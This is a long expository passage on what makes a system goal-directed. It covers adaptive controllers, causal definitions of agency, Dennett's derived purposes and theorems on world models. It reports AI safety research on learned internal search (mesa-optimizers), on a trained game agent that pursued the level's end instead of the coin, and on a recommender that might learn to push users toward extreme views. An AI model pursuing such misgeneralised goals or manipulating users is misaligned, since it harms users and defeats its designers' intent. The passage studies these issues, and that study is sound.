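Here the error is the desired response minus the sum. It doesn't matter to the rule what the numbers stand for. Engineers have used it to cancel echoes on telephone lines and to remove a mother's heartbeat from a recording of her unborn child's. Suppose that both weights start at 0, the step size is 0.1, and the device receives three examples:

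| First input | Second input | Desired response | First weight afterwards | Second weight afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 1.12 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 1 | 7 | 1.999 | 1.003 |

These could be the figures of someone fitting a straight line. The first input is the number of hours since sunrise, the second is a constant that lets the line start above zero, and the desired response is the measured temperature. The fitted line is very nearly

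temperature = 2 × hours + 1

They could equally be the figures of someone training a controller to balance a pole on a cart. The first input is then the pole's lean in degrees, the second is how fast it is falling in degrees per second, and the desired response is how hard a teacher pushes the cart. The controller learns

push = 2 × lean + 1 × speed of fall

The two training runs are identical down to the last digit.

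After training stops, we disturb each product. Suppose the pole is so tall that it falls slowly. Each degree of lean adds 1 degree per second to the speed of its fall every second, and each unit of push subtracts the same amount. If the pole starts at rest with a lean of 4 degrees and nobody pushes it, it will lean by about 15 degrees after two seconds. With the controller running, the lean shrinks to 2.6 degrees after one second and 0.6 after two. The pole then swings past upright by about two thirds of a degree, and from eight seconds on it stays within a tenth of a degree of upright. If it is nudged again, it recovers again. The fitted line predicts 9 degrees for the fourth hour. If the day turns cold, it still predicts 9, and nothing reduces the gap between the prediction and the temperature.

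The two products have the same weights but differ in what happens to their output. The controller's output moves the cart, which changes the next input. The line's formula would also balance the pole if we connected it to the cart's sensors and motor. If we cut the wire to the motor, the controller would keep calculating pushes while the pole fell over. The pole balancer that corrects errors is therefore the whole deployed system, including its sensors and motor, rather than the two weights alone.

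Training reduced the gap between the controller's push and the teacher's, whereas the controller reduces the lean of the pole. If someone changes the first weight from 2 to −2, the controller pushes the wrong way and the pole falls, because the controller has no mechanism for checking its weights. Further training would correct the weight, and could use recorded examples instead of a real pole.

Tolat and Widrow trained a device of this kind, though they tested it only in simulation. Its inputs were pairs of crude images of the pole, taken a tenth of a second apart, and its output was a push in one direction or the other. A single unit was enough to keep the pole from falling, even though the training examples covered only a fraction of the possible situations. The unit adds up its weighted inputs and chooses between the two outputs by comparing the sum to a threshold. It represents no objective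 and runs no search, but it meets the cybernetic criteria once somebody connects it to a cart.

### Verdicts

A bacterium's tumbling resembles trying out random directions and keeping the good ones, so the bacterium at first looks more like a searcher than the pole balancer does. But every trial moves the bacterium, and it cannot go back to its starting point and choose again. Demski makes the same point about a gambler trying out slot machines, who learns from each attempt but also wins or loses by it, so Demski considers this a control problem. The bacterium also has no formula for scoring directions, unless its reaction to a rising concentration counts as one.

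The table leaves out causal definitions of an agent, which also depend on how a system came about. The verdicts on the disputed independence condition are the least certain.

| Definition | SGD | Natural selection | Fitted line | Pole balancer | Bacterium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative feedback | Yes, the slope of the error sets each change | Disputed, because nothing registers the distance from the best value | No | Yes | Yes |
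| Persistence and plasticity | Yes, within limits | Yes, while inherited variation lasts | No | Yes, within limits | Yes, to a modest degree |
| Independence condition | Probably, since one can disconnect the slopes from the update | Unclear | No | Yes, since one can cut the wire to the motor | Probably |
| Optimizer (Hubinger and colleagues) | Yes, if the system includes the error formula | No, it represents no objective | No | No, it runs no search | Probably not |
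| Selection or control (Demski) | Selection, with control in the choice of each step | Selection, though a doubtful case | Neither | Control | Control |
| Optimizing system (Flint) | Yes, together with the weights and data | Yes, for a population together with its environment | No | Yes, together with the pole | Yes, together with its surroundings |

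## Whether a product's goals are its own or its maker's

The pole balancer keeps its pole upright because people trained it to, so one could say the goal is really theirs. The definitions in the last section don't settle this, because they are based on what a system does or what goes on inside it. A causal definition makes it easier to see when to take the maker into account. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that an agent is a system that would change its policy, the rule by which it turns observations into actions, if its actions affected the world differently.

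A firm sets its price to maximise profit, and would change it if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe reduces the flow as well as anything could, but it would be the same size if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues use the rock to criticise an earlier definition by Orseau and colleagues, which counts something as an agent if assuming it has an objective gives a shorter description of its behaviour. That definition considers only what a system actually does, so it may count the rock as an agent.

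### The mouse and the cheese

In the paper's main example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The mouse's chances are therefore

cheese if it tries to go right = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

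cheese if it tries to go left = 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30

If the probability of cheese on the right falls to 0.1, the two figures swap and the mouse should try to go left. They also swap if the ice gets so bad that the mouse reaches its chosen side only a quarter of the time, because trying to go left is then the best way to end up on the right. If both change, the mouse should try to go right again. In general, the advantage of trying to go right over trying to go left is (2*p* − 1)(2*q* − 1), where *p* is the chance of reaching the chosen side and *q* is the chance that the cheese is on the right.

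An ordinary causal diagram of this has three variables: the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese. Each influences the next. The diagram shows how the mouse gets the cheese but not why it went right. So Kenton and colleagues add a "mechanism" variable for each one, which sets how that variable depends on its causes. The mechanism variable for position is *p*, the one for getting the cheese is *q*, and the one for the choice is the mouse's decision rule. They also allow arrows between mechanism variables. If changing *q* changes the decision rule, an arrow runs from *q* to the rule.

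This arrow runs against the order of events, since the mouse chooses before it gets any cheese. This is possible because the mouse has been through the set-up many times and has adjusted its rule to what happened before. To test the arrow, an experimenter has to change *q* for a long series of runs and see what the mouse does once it has finished learning. Moving the cheese once without the mouse's knowledge would show nothing, because the mouse could not respond.

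The change also has to be large enough to alter which choice is better. If *p* drops from 0.75 to 0.6, the chance of getting cheese by going right drops to 0.58, but right is still the better choice, so even a perfectly rational mouse would keep going right. An experimenter who tried only this change would wrongly conclude that the mouse doesn't adapt to the ice.

The decision rule responds to both the ice and the location of the cheese, so another experiment is needed to find out which the mouse cares about. Suppose the experimenter gives the mouse cheese on half the runs, wherever it ends up. The mouse now has no reason to care about slipping, and its rule stops responding to the ice. This shows that the mouse's position mattered only as a means to the cheese. Getting the cheese is not a means to anything else in the diagram, so it counts as the goal. Kenton and colleagues also check that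 the rule stops responding to *q* when the mouse's choice has no effect, for instance because somebody carries the mouse to a random square. If the rule still responded, it might be connected to the cheese for some unrelated reason.

This procedure provably identifies every decision and every goal correctly if certain assumptions hold. These include that agents always do what is best for them after any change, and that only decisions respond to changes in this particular way. The proof is of limited help in disputed cases, because anyone who doubts that a thermostat or a lineage is an agent will also doubt that these assumptions describe it.

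### The rewired thermostat

Suppose someone alters a heater so that it cools the room when it is on. Its thermostat still switches it on whenever the room is too cold. A working heater would halve the gap between the room's temperature and the thermostat's setting every minute. If the room starts 2 degrees too cold and the altered heater cools as strongly as it used to heat, the gap grows to 3 degrees after one minute, then 4.5, then 6.75. In terms of the torpedo's steering constant, the alteration changes *k* from 0.5 to −0.5.

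The thermostat doesn't adapt its rule to the altered heater, so Kenton and colleagues don't count it as an agent. But if its designers had known about the alteration, they would probably have built a thermostat that switches on when the room is too warm. The thermostat and the process that designed, evolved or trained it do adapt when taken together, so Kenton and colleagues' definition counts the two combined as an agent.

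Without any help from its designers, the thermostat meets the cybernetic criteria but not Kenton and colleagues' definition, because the two tests involve different disturbances. Opening a window, as in the cybernetic test, changes the temperature but not how the heater affects it, while altering the heater, as in the other test, changes that effect. A torpedo with crossed rudder cables fails in the same way, but the cybernetic criteria require persistence only "within limits", and most people would put crossed cables outside those limits. Kenton and colleagues say their definition can be read as either an alternative to the cybernetic one or an elaboration of it. The thermostat suggests that it is an alternative, since the thermostat completely satisfies the cybernetic definition and fails theirs.

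They apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out actions and training strengthens those that lead to reward. The resulting policy is usually frozen, so if its actions start to have different effects, it keeps acting as before. Only retraining in the changed environment would produce a different policy. They therefore consider the training process an agent, but generally not the learned policy. They consider it an important insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them.

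This doesn't hold for every kind of training. If someone reverses the pole balancer's motor, its weights of roughly 2 and 1 will push the cart the wrong way. Training it again on the old recorded examples produces the same weights, and the pole falls again, because the recordings don't depend on what the motor does now. But if the teacher learns to balance the pole with the reversed motor, every push signal in the new examples has the opposite sign, and the weights come out at roughly −2 and −1. The teacher adapts to the motor, and the update rule transfers that adaptation to the weights. Reinforcement learning could adapt without a teacher if the reward depended on whether the pole stayed up.

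Recorded data can also make a system adapt in ways that nobody intended. Kenton and colleagues discuss a system that recommends content to people and might learn to push them toward extreme views, because extreme users are easier to predict. An earlier proposal was to reward the system for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of for real clicks. But if engineers fit that model to users' past behaviour, a change in how recommendations sway people will change the model, and therefore what the system learns to recommend. On this definition, the system would then be influencing its users in a goal-directed way, although its designers chose the reward to prevent that.

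Natural selection also passes the test. Suppose every thermometer in the self-copying heaters starts reading 2 degrees too high, so that a heater set to 20 keeps its room at 18. No heater changes its setting in response, but the best setting to inherit is now 22. The population's mean closes a tenth of the gap each generation, reaching about 21.3 after ten. If we treat the spread of set points in the population as its policy, that policy adapts to a change in the effect of each set point. The population therefore passes the test and the individual heater fails it, which is the opposite of Mayr's verdict. The population of stones passes too, because its mean shade follows whichever shade survives best. Anyone who finds McShea's account of goals too generous will object to this test for the same reason.

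### Choosing the variables

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the labels "decision" and "goal" depend on which variables the modeler includes in the diagram. Their example is a blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer made from it, and whether its readings are correct.

| Variables in the diagram | Comes out as the decision | Comes out as the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correct readings | Blueprint | Correct readings |
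| Thermometer, correct readings | Thermometer | Correct readings |
| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |

If people measured temperature on another scale, the factory would have made a slightly different thermometer. Someone who leaves the blueprint out of the diagram will find that the thermometer itself seems to respond to what counts as a correct reading, and will label it a decision. Kenton and colleagues don't think this is unreasonable, since somebody did decide to produce that kind of thermometer. But it also shows how a maker's goal can look like the product's, because the designer's adaptation still affects the result when the diagram has no variable for it.

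zac_kenton (2022) summarised the paper in a post also called *Discovering Agents*, and Ryan Carey, who has worked on causal diagrams of this kind, raised a more basic objection in response. The definition works well once somebody has divided the variables into ordinary ones and mechanisms, but physical systems do not come with this division. Somebody first has to decide what counts as a policy, and what inside the system counts as a representation of its influence on the world. Carey asked whether a spinal reflex is a policy, whether an ant that decides to fight does so because it represents a desire to save its queen, and, if so, how accurate its beliefs about the battle have to be. He doubted that such questions have objectively right answers, and concluded that the definition shows how hard it is to identify agents more than how to identify them.

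Tom Everitt, a co-author of the paper, agreed that the method relies on a division of the variables, but replied that the division follows naturally in a repeated game. For example, a program might repeatedly pick a slot machine and receive a payout. How it picks in the second round depends on its pick and payout in the first, and that payout depended on the machine's odds. If we leave the details of the first round out of the diagram, an arrow remains from the odds to the rule for picking. If we then treat the two rounds as instances of a single game, we have a mechanism diagram, in which the pick is the decision and the payout is the goal.

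This is a good answer for slot machines, where everyone agrees what a round is. In other cases, somebody has to choose what counts as a round. It could be one minute for a heater, one generation for a population of heaters, or one product cycle for a company that makes thermostats. The thermostat's rule never changes if a round is a minute, but it does if a round is a product cycle, because the designers have time to respond. So Everitt's reply reduces Carey's problem to the choice of a round, but that choice can still determine the verdict.

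The number of agents also depends on how detailed the diagram is. In a common form of reinforcement learning, one component, the critic, predicts how much reward each action will bring, and another, the actor, takes the action the critic recommends. A detailed diagram shows two agents, a critic whose goal is accurate predictions and an actor whose goal is a high rating from the critic, so neither has the reward as its goal. A simpler diagram that treats them as one system shows a single agent whose goal is the reward. Kenton and colleagues consider both diagrams accurate. In the discussion of the summary, zac_kenton expected that simplifying a diagram would not change whether it contains any agents, but had no results to show this.

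### Proper agents

Everitt answered Carey's question about the spinal reflex by pointing to its history. Under other conditions, natural selection would have given people other reflexes, so he traced the reflex's agency back to evolution, much as a thermostat inherits its agency from the people who designed it. He said the same about the ant. But he also wanted to identify "proper agents", whose agency is their own and not merely inherited from the process that made them. Humans would qualify because they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again, but the ant probably would not. He described these thoughts as half-developed.

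Inherited agency is a very weak property because, on Everitt's reasoning, every product of selection has it, including products that do nothing. Antlers, for example, would be different if deer had evolved in a different world, and so would the shades of the stones. Only proper agency helps distinguish a swallow from a pair of antlers.

Proper agency is close to Dickinson's second test for rats, in which the experimenter changes which action brings the food and sees whether the animal learns this. Okasha thinks this test is too strict a requirement for having goals. He finds it plausible that an animal with goals must be able to learn something, but argues that it could act on belief-like and desire-like states without being able to learn which of its actions cause which results. If he is right, a system may have a goal of its own even if it fails to adapt when the effects of its actions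 change.

Proper agency also seems to come in degrees. In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues borrow a scale from the philosopher Daniel Dennett that ranks systems by whether they adapt through evolution, learning from experience, planning or learning from others. People respond to cold by putting on coats, whereas a species needs many generations to evolve thicker fur. MacDermott and colleagues suggest measuring how quickly a system adapts, how well it performs afterwards and how many kinds of change it can handle.

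Even a thermostat can move up this scale. Suppose that a machine can both heat and cool, and that its thermostat swaps the two commands whenever the gap between the room's temperature and the set point has grown since the previous reading. If somebody crosses the machine's wires, a gap of 2 degrees grows to 3, the thermostat swaps the commands, and the gap shrinks to 1.5 and then 0.75. This thermostat passes the test that the ordinary one failed. But a designer gave it the swapping rule, and it will fail under other changes. For example, if the machine takes several minutes to respond, the thermostat may keep swapping without ever settling. People can handle far more kinds of change, but presumably their abilities also have limits, which depend on how they evolved. So it is hard to see where to draw a sharp line between proper agents and all other systems.

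A proper agent may also need an internal causal model. The Causal Incentives Working Group, which includes Everitt, reports a 2024 result by him and Jonathan Richens that a system needs such a model to generalise robustly when conditions change. This would bring the causal definition closer to Okasha's suggestion that a goal-directed system must represent its end state. The two requirements still differ, because modelling the effects of one's actions is not the same as representing what one is trying to achieve.

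### Adapting within a conversation

Language models are a harder case than the pole balancer. Their weights usually stay fixed after training, like those of the learned policies Kenton and colleagues exclude. But MacDermott and colleagues note that one can teach a language model some things in the prompt, the text it receives as input, and they place such models at the top of Dennett's scale.

Suppose a user asks a language model to keep a room at 20 degrees by reading a thermometer and sending commands to a heating and cooling machine whose wires are crossed. If the model's heating commands cool the room and it then reverses them, it has adapted without retraining. It might also reverse them as soon as the user mentions the wires. Kenton and colleagues point out that humans are easy to test because one can simply tell them what has changed.

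Whether the model is then a proper agent depends, again, on what counts as a round. The weights define a fixed rule that takes the whole conversation so far and returns the next command (or the probabilities of various commands). If a round is an entire conversation, this rule is the policy, and it never changes. If a round is one reading and one command, the policy maps the latest reading to the next command, and it changed during the conversation.

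Taking the whole conversation as the round is a dubious way to exclude the model, because it would also exclude people. One could describe a person as a fixed rule that takes everything that has happened to them and returns what they do next. Everitt counts humans as proper agents because they adapt during their lives. By the same standard, a network that adapts during a conversation should count too, but only for the kinds of change it can handle. Experiments are needed to find out how many kinds that is. Changing course when actions stop having their usual effects is stronger evidence of adaptation than picking up a fact from the prompt.

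Even if the model does the adapting, the temperature of 20 degrees came from the user. The experiment that separated the ice from the cheese can help here if the user now says that the temperature no longer matters. If the model stops responding to changes in the machine, holding the room at 20 was only a means to doing what the user wanted. If it keeps correcting the temperature, the temperature has become a goal in its own right, wherever it came from. A system can therefore correct toward an end state that somebody else supplied, so calling a goal "its own" may mean either that the system does the correcting or that the end state came from the system.

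### What a trait is for

Even when a product does its own correcting, what its parts are for may still depend on its maker. The philosophers Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander developed the best-known version of this idea, the selected-effects account, in the 1980s and early 1990s. On this account, a trait's function is the effect for which selection favoured it in the past. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but only pumping is their function. Animals with better hearts left more offspring because of the pumping, and this explains why hearts exist today.

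History therefore determines what a heart is for, whatever the heart does now. A diseased heart that can't pump still has the function of pumping, which is why we call it defective. History is also the fact that was missing in the case of the torpedo with a miswired sensor. Judged by its behaviour, the torpedo's goal is the submarine that fired it, but its designers chose the sensor because such sensors find enemy ships. A drawback of the account is that a useful new mutation has no function at first, because selection has not yet favoured it for anything, and an exact copy of a heart that came together by accident would have no function either.

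With the self-copying heaters, we can measure how far a goal is from a function. A heater with a set point of 17 returns its room to 17 degrees after a disturbance, so by the cybernetic criteria its goal is 17. But its ancestors survived because they kept their rooms near 20, so the function of its thermostat is to keep the room near 20. The heater isn't broken in the ordinary sense, since it controls the temperature perfectly well. It reliably produces the wrong temperature. (The distinction that Hubinger and colleagues draw between an AI system's purpose and its goal is similar.)

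If we replace the plants with ones that grow best at 25 degrees, the function doesn't change at once, because no heater has yet survived by keeping its room at 25. After enough generations it presumably does change, but we can't tell from the account when. We could also describe the function as keeping the room at whatever temperature suits the plant, in which case it never changed. The heaters' history limits what the function could be, but it doesn't determine which of these descriptions is correct.

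Biologists sometimes speak of an animal's goal when they mean a function. Worker honeybees eat eggs that other workers have laid, and a biologist might say that the bees eating the eggs want the queen's offspring to survive instead. Okasha points out that a bee's nervous system is too simple for it to want this. The statement is really about why selection favoured eating the eggs.

Okasha thinks that when a behaviour has both a goal and a function, they usually coincide, as when a bird dances to attract a mate. Wright's plankton were supposed to show otherwise, because they follow the light but benefit from something else. Okasha agrees that the plankton's goal and function differ, but only because the benefit accompanies the goal without being caused by reaching it. If reaching the goal did cause the benefit, then reaching it would itself be beneficial and would have just as good a claim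 to be the function, since it is partly a matter of convention which link in a causal chain we single out.

But it isn't clear that the plankton belong there. If the benefit is avoiding predators, as Okasha thinks, and the predators hunt by sight, the dim light may protect the plankton. Dim light would then be part of the causal chain leading to safety, and by his own argument staying in it could be both the goal and the function. The heater set to 17 is a clearer case, because keeping a room at 17 never helped heaters survive.

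Sometimes a behaviour's function belongs to a different organism, so we can't always tell whom a behaviour serves from which organism performs it. Okasha describes an ant infected with a liver fluke, a parasite that needs to get into a sheep to complete its life cycle. Every evening the ant climbs to the top of a blade of grass and clamps its jaws onto the tip, which makes it more likely that a sheep will eat it. Selection favoured flukes that made ants climb, and the climbing does nothing for the ant. According to Okasha, it is as if the ant were pursuing two incompatible goals, since its foraging still serves its own survival.

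### Dennett on derived purposes

Dennett argues that our own purposes are derived too. He starts with a device in an American drinks machine, to show that what it detects depends on why somebody selected it. The device accepts US quarters and certain Panamanian coins, minted between 1966 and 1984, that have the same weight and size. In the United States, accepting one of the Panamanian coins is a mistake. If a drinks company in Panama chooses the device because it accepts those coins, accepting them becomes correct and accepting a US quarter becomes a mistake, although nothing inside the device has changed. If the device had reached Panama by accident, accepting its first Panamanian coin would have been neither correct nor a mistake.

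Few philosophers would object to this account of a vending machine. But John Searle, Jerry Fodor and others thought that people are different, because our thoughts are about things, and our aims are directed at things, without any designer or user making them so. Philosophers call this original intentionality, where "intentionality" means being about something. Dennett responded that our intentionality is "highly derived", in the same way as that of our robots, maps and books, and that ours comes from natural selection. Nanay (2006) finds this response surprising, because someone who wanted to put humans and computers on the same level might have argued instead that the intentionality of computers isn't derived.

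Dennett supports this with a thought experiment. Suppose you want to be alive in the year 2401, so you arrange to hibernate in a capsule. You can't rely on anyone to look after the capsule for four hundred years, so you build it into a robot that can find energy and move out of danger. You will be asleep the whole time, so the robot has to make its own plans. However clever these plans are, the robot has its aims because you wanted to survive. Dennett thinks our relation to our genes is much like the robot's relation to you, because natural selection built our bodies to preserve our genes.

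The comparison has a weak point, because the sleeper wants something and genes do not. If natural selection has no inner representation of any goal, it is hard to see how it could give us one in the way that a designer gives a robot a purpose. Dennett can reply that a reason doesn't have to begin in somebody's mind, since the reason hearts pump existed before anyone thought of it. But then calling our purposes derived mainly means that selection explains why we have them. Most biologists would agree with that, and it is close to the title of Daly's commentary.

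Explaining where a goal came from does not make it less real or make it someone else's. A woman who learned Spanish from her mother is still the one speaking it. When the wind blows a swallow off course, the swallow's own nervous system brings it back, whatever produced that nervous system. Even a torpedo would keep steering toward its target if its designers had died years before.

This is a good reply to the ethologist David McFarland, who, as Okasha reports, held that even human behaviour isn't really goal-directed and that natural selection has merely programmed us to think it is. It doesn't refute Dennett, who accepts that describing people as having goals can be useful and correct, but denies that some deeper fact, independent of selection and of how best to interpret us, determines what those goals are.

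Dennett's view faces a more serious test when a person's goal conflicts with the function of a trait. Selection favoured sexual desire at least partly because it led to offspring, yet a monk may take a vow of celibacy and keep it for life. If the monk's aims got their content directly from selection, we would have to say that he is wrong about what he wants, which is hard to believe. Dennett could answer that selection gave us a general ability to form and revise aims, just as the sleeper gave the robot an ability to plan. The robot might then take up projects that do nothing for the sleeper. But then the robot's aims, like the monk's, would be its own in every way that affects what it does.

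## When selection yields goal-directed products, and the evidence from trained networks

Dennett's sleeper gave the robot the ability to make its own plans because nobody could list in advance what would happen over four hundred years. Natural selection and gradient descent can't anticipate anything, but they may still favour products that adjust, because fixed responses do badly when conditions vary.

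The self-copying heaters can illustrate this. Let the temperature outside vary from room to room around an average of 5 degrees. Some heaters have a thermostat set to 20 degrees, and the rest have a plain burner that always adds 15 degrees. If it is exactly 5 degrees outside every room, both kinds keep the plant at 20, and the plain burner has fewer parts that can break. If the weather varies, the burner leaves some rooms too cold and others too hot. With the same survival rule as before and a bell-shaped spread of outside temperatures, the average burner's chance of survival is

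√(9 / (9 + *v*))

where *v* is the variance of the outside temperature. With a standard deviation of 4 degrees, *v* is 16 and the chance is 60%. Suppose thermostats malfunction often enough to kill one heater in ten whatever the weather, so that 90% of those heaters survive. They then have the advantage once the standard deviation exceeds about 1.5 degrees. More selection among the burners wouldn't help, because 15 degrees is already the best fixed output.

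Slow changes favour the thermostat much less. If the weather were the same in every room and warmed by 0.1 degrees per generation, selection could adjust the burners and stay about 1 degree behind, as it did with the moving set point.

A heater could also store a separate response for each kind of weather, but covering every combination of ten outside temperatures, ten wind speeds and ten levels of sunshine would require a thousand entries. The thermostat stores one number and doesn't need to detect the cause of the cold. It needs to sense the room's temperature and have time to change it, so feedback doesn't help when there is no time to adjust, as in the snake's strike.

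This argument explains why selection might produce negative feedback. It doesn't explain internal search, since a thermostat doesn't search for anything.

### When a search is worth its cost

Hubinger and colleagues offer a separate argument for mesa-optimizers, the trained networks that run a search of their own. They measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of policies still under consideration. Training has a total of *P* bits to spend on *N* different situations. It can spend them on tuning the network's fixed responses, or it can spend *f*(*x*) of them on building a search that contributes *x* bits whenever the network runs. Each situation then gets

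(*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x*

The tuning is divided by *N* because they assume every situation needs a completely different policy. The search isn't divided, because the network can direct all of it at whatever situation it is in. One more bit of search therefore helps as long as training uses fewer than *N* bits to produce it.

They leave *f* open. If we let *P* be 10,000 and *f*(*x*) be *x*², the best choices are as follows.

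| Situations | Best amount of search | Bits per situation | Bits per situation without search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 1,002.5 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 50 | 125 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 100 (the whole budget) | 100 | 10 |

The search hardly matters with ten situations but accounts for essentially all of the performance with a thousand. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model, and its assumption about separate policies is the most likely to mislead, because many chess positions call for similar moves. A good rule of thumb therefore serves many positions, and the effective number of situations is smaller than the number of positions.

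Their other argument is that a training process that prefers short descriptions might produce a network that can solve any maze, even if it trained on only one. The list of turns for a maze gets longer as the maze does, but a program that finds its way through mazes stays the same length. They list several other features of training that could matter.

| Feature | Expected effect on learned search | Reason |
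|---|---|---|
| Network can store intermediate results | Favours it | A long calculation can continue from one step to the next |
| Large network | Favours it | More kinds of algorithm fit |
| People in the environment | May favour it | Predicting people's choices may require machinery that the network can reuse for its own |
| Penalty on running time | Disfavours it | Stored rules of thumb are quicker |
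| Search that programmers build in | Disfavours it | The network has less need to learn one |
| Training by small steps | May prevent it | Half of a search algorithm may be worse than none |

The last row is a serious obstacle. In the heater example, each heater either has a thermostat or doesn't, and some had one from the start. Gradient descent has to move from rules of thumb to a working search, and every network along the way has to perform reasonably well. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues expected learned search mainly in systems more advanced than those of the time, and they considered the conditions for it poorly understood.

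They use the same budget argument to explain why plants rely on heuristics. They argue that evolution has to cover a huge range of situations, whereas animals with nervous systems can work out what to do on the spot. But a tree that regrows after being cut down corrects a large disturbance without any search. Varied conditions favour simpler kinds of correction as well as search, so we can't tell from a varied environment alone which to expect.

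### Which of several goals

If selection does produce a system that pursues something, we still need to ask what it pursues. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has proposed a behavioral selection model, in which a pattern inside a network persists if it causes behaviour that gets the pattern selected. The outcome also depends on how likely each pattern was to arise in the first place.

An example from Hubinger and colleagues shows why both parts are necessary. In training, pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else turns it on. The reward depends on the lamp. A network that maximises button presses and one that maximises lamplight behave identically, so they earn the same reward. The delay reveals that the reward comes from the lamp, but training can't use this to favour the network that maximises lamplight, because it selects networks by their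 behaviour.

Suppose that button-seekers are three times as likely to arise as lamp-seekers. If both earn the same reward, the ratio stays at three to one however long selection continues. But if the button sometimes fails, so that button-seekers leave only 90% as many copies per round as lamp-seekers, the two are about equally common after ten rounds. After thirty, lamp-seekers outnumber button-seekers by about eight to one. So a small difference in training conditions can eventually outweigh a large difference in how likely each kind is to arise.

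This arithmetic describes a population of copies, which only loosely resembles how SGD changes a single network. In practice, nobody knows the priors. A network with no goal, only a habit of pressing buttons, would also earn as much as either of the others. The model therefore gives a reason to expect goals only if there is also a reason for habits to do worse, such as variation in the conditions.

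### What robust decisions require

*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that robust adaptation requires a causal model. A simple forecasting task shows how the proof works.

A forecaster predicts each day whether it will rain and scores a point for each correct prediction. It rains with probability 0.8, so the best strategy is to predict rain every day. If somebody forces a randomly chosen share *m* of days to be dry, and the forecaster knows *m* but not which days, the chance of rain falls to 0.8 × (1 − *m*). The best prediction switches to dry when *m* exceeds 0.375, because the chance of rain is then below 0.5. An observer who sees only the value of *m* at which the forecaster switches can calculate that the original chance of rain was 0.5/(1 − 0.375), or 0.8.

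The observer can also test whether the forecaster has learned what causes rain. Suppose somebody turns a barometer's needle to "storm" by hand and tells the forecaster. The switch should still come at 0.375, because turning the needle doesn't make it rain. A forecaster who had learned only that storms and low readings go together would predict rain too often.

Richens and Everitt generalise this procedure. In almost all decision tasks of a certain kind, the best decisions under a large set of such changes reveal the causal relations and probabilities of all the variables that affect the score. If the system has low regret, meaning that it scores only slightly below the best possible score, the observer can still recover an approximate causal model. When regret is small, the model's errors grow in proportion to it, and the model may omit weak causal links. In simulations of 1,000 random environments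 with two hidden variables, the recovered models were more accurate when regret was lower.

The theorem assumes that the system does well under every change of the relevant type to a single variable, and under every random mixture of these changes, which is far more than any training run covers. It also applies only to decisions that don't affect the score by changing the environment. This condition fits forecasting but excludes torpedoes, thermostats and the pole balancer, which all work by changing what they respond to.

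The theorem also does not show what a system's goal is. Richens and Everitt assume the score is known. They also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find the best decisions for any score that depends on the model's variables. A forecaster who wanted to mislead farmers about the rain would need the same causal model as an honest one.

### Agents that accept many goals

A later theorem, in *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), covers agents that receive a goal as an input and then act to achieve it. The environment has a finite number of states, all visible to the agent, and fixed probabilities of moving from one state to another. A goal can be a sequence of steps, and its depth is the number of steps.

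Their method extracts a model by giving the agent either-or goals. For example, one could ask the agent either to press a green button and then have a door open more than *r* times in ten pushes, or to press a red button and have it open *r* times or fewer. If each push opens the door with probability 0.7, a competent agent presses green for any *r* up to 6 and red from 7 onward. One can estimate from this switch that the probability is about 0.7, and using more pushes gives a finer estimate.

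If the agent can handle goals of depth *n*, and its chance of success is always at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible, then the error in the recovered probability *p* is at most

√(2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)))

For *p* = 0.5 and *δ* = 0.1, this is about 0.25 at a depth of 10 and 0.024 at a depth of 1,000. Even an agent with only a tenth of the best possible success rate would reveal the probability to within about 0.07 at a depth of 1,000.

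Real agents fail completely at some goals, which makes this bound useless. So Richens and colleagues also tested agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents did fail completely at some goals, but the average error of the recovered model still shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√*n* as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

An agent that only has to bring about the right next state needs no such model. Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect choices at this depth give no information about the probabilities. This fits the thermostat, which needs only one comparison. The result also casts doubt on the "good regulator" theorem of 1970, a well-known claim from cybernetics that people often cite as showing that every good controller must be a model of what it controls. Richens and colleagues object that the theorem shows only that such a controller responds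 in a fixed way to each state, possibly the same way to all of them.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment or behave partly at random, and to less general agents. The sceptical reading applies to all these versions. Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's behaviour contains enough information to reconstruct the environment, but not that the agent uses a model to plan. The term "world model" is also loose. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people use it for anything from a video generator to a predictor of the next state. And since somebody gives the agent each new goal, the result concerns what it takes to pursue many goals, not which goal a system will pursue when left alone.

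### The runner and the coin

In 2022, Langosco and colleagues published the standard demonstration that a trained network can pursue something other than the rewarded outcome. They trained agents on a video game that rewarded them for reaching a coin, which always lay at the end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents still ran to the end.

In training, reaching the coin and reaching the end were the same event, as with the lamp and the button. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) propose a measure that makes the difference between the two situations explicit. They follow Dennett's idea that we may attribute a goal to a system when this helps predict its behaviour. They work out how a system with the candidate goal would behave at each possible level of skill, and keep the level that best predicts the actual behaviour. The score is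 the average improvement in the logarithm of the predicted probability, compared with predicting at random.

In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right. The mouse scores 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, if it always goes to the cheese, 0.19 if it does so 80% of the time, and 0 if it goes left or right at random.

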